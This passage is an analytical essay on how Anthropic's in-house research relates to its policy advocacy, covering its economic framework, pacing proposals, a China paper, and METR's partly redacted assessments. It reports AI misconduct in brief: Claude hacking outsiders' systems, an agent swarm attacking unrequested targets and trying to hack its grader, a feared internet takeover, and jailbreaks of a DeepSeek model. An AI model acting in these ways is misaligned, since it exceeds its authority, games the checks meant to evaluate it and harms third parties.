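Amodei then replied at length to a list of Calvin's criticisms, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but defended its record as a whole. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and that supporting it had been politically dangerous at the time. That is a fair point about 2025, but it does not explain why the company's draft a year later was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

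Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems, also on Calvin's list, has had less attention but may matter more. In it, the company blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents were not best understood as evidence of "misaligned goals". The company later retreated from that claim, and Amodei put the letter among the things it could have handled better. People can reasonably disagree about a draft bill, but whether Claude was pursuing the wrong goals is a factual question, and lawmakers have few ways to check the company's answer.

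### Briefing presidential candidates

A week before the leak, Anthropic was advertising for a Political Programs lead to "build and run" a programme for the 2028 presidential election. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, the lead will identify likely candidates in both parties and offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms". The lead will also prepare Anthropic's executives for these conversations and plan for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration.

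Companies normally deal with campaigns through their government affairs staff. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen such a formal programme before and took it as an attempt to shape or fend off regulation. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, thought Anthropic was starting early on a relationship with whoever will be president in 2029. Her reading fits the company's recent experience better. Anthropic estimated that one administration had cost it billions of dollars in business, and offering the same briefing to every serious candidate is an easy way to make sure the next administration already knows the company.

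The advert says Anthropic wants political candidates to understand "the technology and the case for governing it well". Candidates do need to understand AI, and few other organisations could tell them as much about it, but making the case for governing it well is advocacy. The person who briefs them will also help the company's leaders set political strategy and run its political funding. Anthropic has not said whether the post belongs to Heck's team, or how it will separate the briefings from the donations. Without some separation, a campaign that wanted a neutral explanation of AI would have to get it from the person who manages the company's political money.

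## How research reaches policy advocacy

Heck's team needs evidence for what it tells governments, and Clark's researchers produce a good deal of it. For a finding to affect the law this way, Anthropic has to collect data, publish a study, write a proposal based on it, and send lobbyists to argue for the proposal. The company says it wants its research to have this effect. On its policy page, it promises to keep publishing what it learns about how people use Claude, "so that policymakers can stay informed", and it presents its own studies alongside its proposals.

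Footnotes and links often show which studies Anthropic used in a proposal. The lobbying that follows is harder to trace, because lobbying reports list bills but not the company's position on them. Anthropic has also said little about how Clark's and Heck's staff work together, apart from its July description of Societal Impacts as a team that worked closely with Policy.

### The Economic Policy Framework

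In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for how the United States should respond if AI disrupts employment. It lists no individual authors. The proposals are grouped into three tiers by how high unemployment rises: around 5 per cent, around 10 per cent, and above any past peak.

Anthropic had used three scenarios before, in a list of policy ideas drawn up after consulting experts with differing politics. AI News' *Anthropic shares policy ideas to prepare for AI-driven economic shifts* described that list as a way to widen the discussion, not to advocate particular outcomes, but by June the company was making recommendations.

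Six of the framework's 30 notes cite research by Anthropic or by Anton Korinek, the economist who joined the Institute at its launch. The three that cite Anthropic's own research do little to support particular proposals. One cites part of the early evidence on entry-level employment. Another cites research showing that Americans use Claude more than people in any other country, which is part of Anthropic's reason for starting with American policy. The third cites the Economic Index as an example of the kind of measurement Anthropic wants more of.

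The framework relies more on papers Korinek wrote with economists outside the company. One, with Joseph Stiglitz, provides the theory behind its boldest position, which is that Anthropic would support regulation to slow how quickly firms replace workers with AI if unemployment reached about 10 per cent and the economy could not adapt. Another supports the warning that tax revenue would fall behind if income shifted from workers to owners of capital, because governments tax labour more heavily. Korinek published at least two of the three papers before he joined Anthropic. The company may have adopted his views because he argued for them internally, or it may have hired him because it already found them persuasive.

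Most of the other evidence concerns how well similar policies have worked in the past. Anthropic reports the disappointing results along with the good ones:

| Proposal | Tier | What the cited evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Investment accounts for every American | 1 | No study cited |
| Wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs | 1 | Good results in the US, less encouraging ones in Canada and Germany |
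| Easier entry to licensed occupations | 1 | Licensing reduces employment and raises prices |
| Tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff | 1 | Can save jobs, but can also prop up weak firms |
| Training grants | 1 | Mixed for traditional programmes, better for short ones tied to employers |
| Better job-matching services | 1 | Modest effects |
| Longer unemployment benefits in a downturn | 2 | Help families keep spending and do little to discourage job searches |

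Anthropic's first proposal is the only one without a study. It would extend the investment accounts that the federal government already seeds at birth, eventually to all working-age adults, and let shares in AI companies fund some of them. Anthropic argues that money invested early has longer to grow, which is true but does not show that the accounts would help displaced workers more than spending the same money on longer unemployment benefits. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

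The order of the proposals suits Anthropic in one respect. The company recommends starting now on accounts that hold AI shares, which would give voters a reason to want AI companies to prosper. It puts levies on AI use, which would cost it money directly, in the third tier, among ideas it is "not yet ready to advocate". But Anthropic also asks the government to make AI companies report how they affect workers, and rules that slowed the replacement of workers would reduce its sales when customers most wanted to buy.

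The evidence about AI itself is much thinner than the evidence about the remedies. It consists of slower growth in some entry-level employment and economic models with conflicting results. Anthropic bases its case for preparing early on uncertainty, so McCrory's finding a month later that AI had not yet had a significant effect does not undermine it. But the decision to prepare for mass unemployment is a judgement about risk that no study in the notes could settle.

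The company's lobbying is consistent with the framework, but some of it came first. The framework calls for more investment in statistical agencies, and Anthropic's lobbyists had already discussed those agencies' budgets with Congress in the first quarter. It also recommends that companies report AI's effects on jobs. Two bills on the lobbyists' second-quarter list would apparently require this, and Anthropic presumably supported them. If so, the framework was partly a public statement of positions the company was already arguing for in private.

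Anthropic published its most detailed study of the problem three months after its recommendations. *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own predictions about AI and see the implications for jobs, growth and unemployment. In the technical report behind it, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, which they place well beyond mainstream estimates of AI's effect. Anthropic does not say which future is most likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The economists could have shared early results with whoever wrote the framework, but nobody outside the company could have used the model to check the proposals in June.

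Anthropic wrote in the framework that it expects to develop its thinking on the third tier with the Institute, policymakers and outside researchers. This is the clearest documented link between Clark's unit and the company's policy proposals. In March, Anthropic seemed to assign open questions to the Institute and settled positions to the Public Policy team. For the third tier, the researchers who study a question will also help the company decide what to recommend.

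### Amodei's call to slow AI development

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not want to halt training. Nolan (2026) reported the essay the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

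He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

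His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
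3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Institute's measurements of AI progress came out five days later. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered them on 17 September. In its introduction to the measurements, Anthropic linked to Amodei's essay and wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing, "as called for by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei". It also said the outside evaluators would monitor measures like these.

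The study was probably under way well before the chief executive's essay appeared, since the researchers had sampled work from July. More importantly, the Institute had published much of the argument in June. These dates don't fit the simple account that the chief executive took a position and his researchers then found numbers to support it.

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark called for the option to slow or pause frontier AI development and explained why this would be difficult. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. In *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, The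 Next Web considered this part of the paper more significant than the productivity figures.

Amodei linked to the June paper when he gave his first reason, so the connection between the study and his proposal is documented. It is unclear whether the paper changed his mind, since he runs the company and could have seen the same internal data without it. The September measurements were probably more useful for carrying out his proposal than for forming it, because evaluators would need such figures to check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

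Favaro and Clark also wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That the Institute published an argument for an option the chief executive rejects suggests that its job was not to justify whatever he wanted. However, in the June paper Favaro and Clark also promised that the Institute would "take actions" to help build the systems a credible pause would require, which goes beyond research and sounds much like advocacy.

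Anthropic's policy on self-improving AI became much more specific between June and November. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June proposals, lists automated AI research as a fourth danger because it could amplify the other three, but describes society's defences against it as less developed and needing much more work. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit requires an agreed way to measure speed, and the Institute had proposed one in the meantime. The order of events suggests that the research helped make the proposal practical, though Anthropic has not described how the outline came about.

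None of these measurements shows that slowing down would make AI safer. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, but that is his informed opinion, as is his forecast about the swarm. Even the evidence of acceleration is less clear than Amodei implies in his essay. METR, which saw the company's confidential data in October, wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

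The pretraining loss figures that Kaplan released in December also served the proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures, then listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. He was plainly writing in support of pacing, but research that serves a policy can still be useful if the researcher is willing to criticize particular ways of carrying it out, as Kaplan was.

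### The paper on competition with China

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, contains almost none of the company's own research. Anthropic said the paper "explains our views" on competition between the United States and China. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and has a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese developers are nearly level with American ones.

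The paper names no author. It carries the label "Policy", but Anthropic had put the same label on the Institute's research agenda a week earlier, so the label does not identify the team. The content is a better clue. The paper ends by asking the government to do three things, all on subjects that the company assigned to the Public Policy team in March or has since listed among its policy positions:

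- close the loopholes through which Chinese companies get American chips, including smuggling and the use of data centres abroad
- punish and deter distillation, perhaps by making clear in law that it is illegal
- promote exports of American AI

Heck's team most likely wrote it, perhaps with help from others in the company.

The evidence comes mainly from outside analyses, government bodies and the press. One analysis projected that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. An American government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. As evidence that chips reach China despite the controls, Anthropic cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion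 worth of servers and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-East Asian data centres.

These sources are decent evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips and work hard to get more. They are weaker evidence that distillation keeps China close to the frontier. Anthropic can see suspicious accounts on its own service, but it doesn't estimate in the paper how much Chinese models have gained from them.

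Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* listed seven assumptions that he considered unfounded. He accused Anthropic of postponing its forecast, since Amodei had earlier predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. This is one of his weaker points, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates.

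Ding's objection about the speed of adoption is better. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that the source for this claim was a discussion of the war in Ukraine. His own research covers more than ten technologies that spread across whole economies, and armies took decades to adapt to electricity. A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding did not take the possibility of very rapid AI improvement seriously enough. That is a fair reply about how capable the models may become, but it does not answer his point that organisations take time to use them.

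Anthropic's own researchers have often made Ding's point. Three weeks after the China paper, Favaro and Clark wrote that slow human institutions would limit how quickly most people felt the effects of AI, even if it could improve itself. Korinek told NPR in September that AI would have no economic impact if "nobody uses it". Armies may adopt new tools faster than ordinary businesses, especially in wartime, but the China paper needed an argument for that. A reviewer from the Institute could have asked for one, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether anyone at the Institute read the draft.

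Ding also accused Anthropic of ignoring evidence against its position, which is only partly fair. The paper does address two common objections to export controls, that they push China to build its own chip industry and that they force Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods. But it answers each briefly and does not discuss whether tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. That omission became more important in September, when Amodei made international coordination the third step of his plan. He still wants to keep the controls because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only if they are ahead.

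Ding had expected more debate about the paper. He thought there was little because many of the people best placed to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. He offered no figures, and experts may have had other reasons to stay silent. But if he is right, the company's hiring is weakening the outside criticism its policy papers need.

### What Clark has said about policy since March

Clark has continued to comment on policy since he handed the subject to Heck. He has agreed with the company's proposals on most points, and they may include one of his ideas. In March, he suggested subsidising wages in work such as teaching and nursing. In June, Anthropic proposed higher benefits for displaced workers who take jobs in understaffed fields, including education and healthcare. Many others have had similar ideas, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

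Clark said on Odd Lots that Anthropic had proposed something like outside approval of new models. The company's summary of its June proposals only partly supports this. Under the proposals, the government could block or deter a dangerous release, while outside evaluators would publish a review of the developer's tests. Still, Clark was closer to the June policy than the company's October draft bill was. The summary called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft bill did not provide for any.

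Clark has been bolder than the company about dates. In May he predicted a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the prediction in a preview of the Institute's agenda. The paper he published with Favaro a month later gave no probability. Journalists and lawmakers are more likely to remember the number than the paper's caveats, and the number makes a stronger argument for acting soon. Clark gave the forecast as his own, but while promoting a research agenda.

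In remarks to NPR in September, Clark went directly from discussing research to recommending policy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) described the extreme case in the new economic scenarios, in which GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace. Clark said such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and added, "Policymakers should get ready to spend."

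In its framework, Anthropic agrees that supporting workers could take a lot of public money, but is more cautious about where it would come from. It warns that the United States may have large deficits when the trouble starts, and that if inflation or a fiscal crisis arrived at the same time, the country might have to rely on reforms that need no new spending. Clark did not contradict this, because he was talking about a future with very high growth. But Anthropic had declined to say how likely that future was, and a listener could easily have mistaken his advice for a finding of the study.

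### Whether the two units should be closer

The best argument for close links between research and advocacy is that proposals improve when people who know the evidence help write them. The economic framework is more candid than most corporate policy papers about which remedies have worked badly. Its notes draw on literature that Korinek and his colleagues know well, although Anthropic has not said who compiled them. The China paper, which has no visible connection to the Institute, makes bolder claims and says less about what might be wrong with them. The two documents are a small sample and cover different subjects, but the comparison favours involving researchers.

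Separating research from policy advocacy would help most with the choice of topics. Even accurate studies can give governments a one-sided picture if the company studies only questions whose answers are likely to help it. Anthropic has published extensively on how fast AI is improving, which strengthens its case for new rules. It does not appear to have published a study of whether export controls work as well as it says, or whether investment accounts would help people who lose their jobs. Unfavorable findings on either would be awkward for Heck's team.

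Clark's researchers could keep advising on proposals while someone other than the Public Policy team or the chief executive chose some of the research questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a natural choice for this role because it helped develop the Institute's agenda. A good first question would be whether the government should tax AI use by the token, by computing power or by revenue. Anthropic has said it will study such taxes, and the Institute is supposed to help it decide whether to support one.

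## Whether research inside a company can be independent of its interests

Suppose the Institute's economists studied a tax on AI use and concluded that governments should charge it by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies bill their customers. Anthropic would have a strong financial reason to dislike the result. It could influence such research without anyone falsifying a number, by avoiding the question, keeping data from the researchers, asking for changes before publication, cutting their budget, or leaving them worried about their careers.

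### Safeguards for the Institute's researchers

Anthropic has disclosed the most about how it chooses research questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helped develop the Institute's agenda, and the company invites outsiders to comment on it. But an agenda with dozens of questions lets a company postpone the awkward ones for years without refusing any. A review of the evidence on retraining programmes, linked from the agenda, is stronger evidence of independence. Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff wrote it with David Roodman, an independent researcher. Anthropic recommends training grants in its economic framework, so an outsider helped judge the evidence for one of its proposals.

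Anthropic's researchers can see more data than anyone outside the company, which makes their results hard to check. The company has responded by letting in outside evaluators and testing a way to share data on how people use Claude, but neither measure covers everything the Institute publishes.

Anthropic has not published any rule on who must approve an Institute study, or on whether the Public Policy team or the communications staff may ask for changes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined in November 2025 to work on Claude's character, said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself. He did not say whether they asked for changes. A courtesy over a personal blog post is weak evidence about how the company handles research.

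Anthropic has not disclosed any reserved computing power or protected budget for the Institute. Researchers who depend on a weekly allocation have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides it.

Staff careers are the hardest problem, and Anthropic has disclosed no safeguard for them. A university can give a professor tenure, but the Institute's staff have no known equivalent, apart from Korinek's option of returning to his university. Even the Trust is not fully insulated, since Cuéllar left it for an executive post. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Institute's employees would not meet that standard, because Anthropic pays their salaries.

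### Clark's two answers

At the launch, Clark told Field that one reason to expect openness was the co-founders' "similar values" about disclosure. Those values protect researchers only while the founders stay in charge and keep agreeing. Field pointed out that many technology companies favour transparency until it hurts their business.

His other reason was commercial. He said Anthropic had always seen its spending on safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center", because much of the work would "help businesses trust us".

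This is a good argument for the Institute's survival. Companies short of money tend to cut departments that earn nothing, and Clark spoke while the Pentagon dispute threatened billions of dollars in sales. It also gives Anthropic a reason to publish some bad news, since customers would learn to ignore researchers who never found a fault.

But it lets customers decide which research is worth paying for. A bank choosing an AI supplier wants to know whether Claude will leak its data. It has much less reason to care whether lonely people become dependent on Claude, which the Institute also plans to study. And Anthropic would lose no trust by shelving a damaging study that nobody outside had heard of. The profit motive favours disclosure mainly when outsiders might find out anyway, so Clark's remark weakens the case for independence on the most damaging findings.

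### METR's assessment and what Anthropic removed

The evaluation group METR has tested how much outsiders can find out. It put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

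METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

The main public evidence of an acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Readers who have only this evidence could reasonably conclude that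 the acceleration is much smaller than METR believes.

METR saw more than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

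Anthropic has a coherent reason for the redactions, since a company that wants the whole industry to slow down should not publish instructions for speeding up. But the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind any particular one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted that it had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

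A British parliamentary committee has since asked for the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", a trade-off she said Anthropic was still assessing. She then linked the accelerating pace of AI to Dario Amodei's call to slow development and his principles for new laws. Anthropic was using the finding to support its policy while withholding the evidence from legislators.

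Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A confidential copy would meet White's objection that rivals could learn from the material. Anthropic might still fear a leak, but White had not mentioned that risk.

### METR's criticism of the company's own reports

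METR has also reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports, which are company documents and not Institute studies, but are in-house research on the same subject. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) showed that Anthropic was less confident in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true speedup might plausibly exceed two.

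METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible as a description of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the omission if METR had not read both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about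 overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

### How independent METR is

METR's terms with Anthropic improved over the autumn. For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and the November assessment showed that a company can withhold a lot without a veto.

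Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which those companies sell. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admitted having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

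The most serious of these objections is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors. The objection about friendships is weaker, because evaluators who wanted to please their friends would be unlikely to have said publicly that the February report failed to support its conclusion. The November estimate is a poorer test of METR's independence, because rapid acceleration was already Amodei's main argument for slowing down.

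### The data pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outsiders designed studies and the company ran them on its own usage data. The partners were METR, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. It worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote questions to ask about every conversation, for example whether Claude pushed back on the user.
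2. They tried them on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the originals.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. Claude then answered them for each conversation in the sample, and the system grouped similar answers.
4. Anthropic's staff checked the groups and sent the researchers descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

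The contracts allowed the company to review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic wrote that the researchers could otherwise publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for the company. It has also released the data they received, so others can repeat their analysis.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the company asked for some corrections to how the researchers described its method. It withheld or edited groups covering between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations in each study because those groups described how users had evaded its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading groups. These interventions were modest, and the company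 told the researchers its reasons for them.

Anthropic kept control in other ways. It chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and gave its Societal Impacts team the final say on what data to share. The sample left out all business customers, although their conversations might show the most about how AI affects jobs. The exemption for confidential information could also become broad, as METR's redacted assessment showed.

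The researchers also had to trust Claude's summaries of conversations they could not see. Anthropic warned them that these summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. The warning is sensible, since a model told to find a fault in every conversation will find one. But a researcher with alarming results would have had to decide how much to discount them on the company's advice.

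None of the findings so far would embarrass Anthropic much:

- Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people still set the direction.
- Oxford's early results linked warmth from Claude to more positive users, and refusals to users pushing back.
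- METR's early results suggested that newer models save programmers more time.

The right to publish inconvenient findings has therefore not been tested in a difficult case. Anthropic also described the pilot as slow and resource-intensive and has not decided how far to expand it.

### Disputes at OpenAI and Facebook

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left the company in September 2025. According to *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, published by Wired that December, he told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. People close to the team told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

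OpenAI disputed this and said it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was putting the technology into the world. Many people would want an AI company to take that responsibility. A manager could also use Kwon's argument as a respectable reason to hold back a study until the company has a solution to announce with it.

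The public evidence is mostly one message and anonymous accounts, so it doesn't settle who was right. But the alleged pressure was on what the team could publish, and outsiders learned of it only because people left and talked. Cunningham later joined METR. He and several colleagues, including Zoë Hitzig, had written OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. Hitzig is now at the Anthropic Institute.

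Anthropic has published the kind of finding that OpenAI's critics said was becoming difficult to release at OpenAI, including the fall in Anthropic's own junior hiring. No Institute researcher appears to have publicly made the kind of complaint that Cunningham made to his colleagues. But the Institute is only nine months old, and Anthropic's sales have been growing throughout that time.

Facebook's case is more serious, because the company had the findings and kept them private. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, Wall Street Journal, September 2021) described slides that the company's researchers had shown to colleagues. One from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents. Six months before the article appeared, Mark Zuckerberg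 had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Those were fair points about the slide. If Facebook had published the research itself, other scientists could have debated it two years earlier.

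Facebook's researchers had apparently been frank, so working for the company had not stopped them from finding something damaging. Facebook's failure was in not publishing the findings. In August 2021, two senators asked for its research on children's mental health, and the company refused, saying that confidentiality encouraged frank internal discussion. Anthropic's refusal to Byrne is similar in form, but Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion and says it broadly agrees.

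Relying on leaks can also make companies more secretive. After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook closed some internal discussion groups to most employees. A company that fears another leak may ask its researchers fewer questions whose answers could damage it.

### What drug trials suggest

Two disputes can't show how often a company's interests affect research. Medicine has much better evidence, because drug companies pay for many trials and other funders pay for trials of similar treatments. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared the two kinds of trial.

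Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on a treatment's effectiveness 27 per cent more often than other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 34 per cent more often (19 to 51). If half of the other studies favoured a treatment, the first figure would imply that about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones did. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

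The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual tests of quality, and they were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping participants or staff from knowing who received which treatment. So carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. Companies may have compared their drugs with weak alternatives or left poor results unpublished. They may also have chosen to test drugs that were more likely to work, which would not be bias. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results. That mismatch is easy to recognise in "not yet by a factor of 2".

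The comparison with Anthropic has limits. A drug trial's sponsor usually wants the product to work. Anthropic's preferred result from a study of employment is less obvious, since large effects impress investors and alarm voters. Many countries also require companies to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice, but nobody registers the Institute's studies. Most importantly, the Cochrane team had independent trials for comparison, and there are almost no independent studies of Claude's usage data. The 27 per cent figure is therefore a reason to expect some tilt in company research, but it can't be used to estimate how large that tilt is at Anthropic.

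### The case for research by insiders

Anthropic argues that the Institute belongs inside the company because some changes are visible there first. The METR assessment supports this. According to Mowshowitz, the data on unreleased models made it hard to maintain that AI progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anyone looking only at released models could still argue that. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the company's data had stayed entirely private, well-informed outsiders would probably have kept underestimating the pace.

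Amodei adds in the October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that a company has to be at the frontier to influence how others behave, an idea he calls the "race to the top". Calvin's complaints had included Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI development work. Anthropic considered the figure a disclosure in the public interest, but Calvin saw it as evidence that the company was speeding up a process it called dangerous. Amodei replied that such work was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He also welcomed harsh criticism of companies like his, calling it a sign of "strong antibodies against corporate power".

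The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Being at the frontier lets Anthropic's researchers see things early, and it also gives the company more to lose from what they report. But the METR staff who saw the unreleased data did not work for Anthropic. They needed access, which outsiders can get if a company grants it or a government compels it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then judge the evidence on bottlenecks without publishing it where competitors could read it.

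Carlsmith's account of his previous job suggests a standard for the Institute's published work. His research team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, wanted thoughtful readers who did not trust its staff to be able to follow its reasoning and point out its mistakes. The Institute's June paper partly meets that standard by reporting the test on which its models did badly, but those readers still cannot see the records behind its findings.

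Anthropic gave the researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR a written right to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company, with four exceptions. Giving Clark's researchers the same right, with the same exceptions, and publishing the text would be an improvement and would not reveal any trade secrets.
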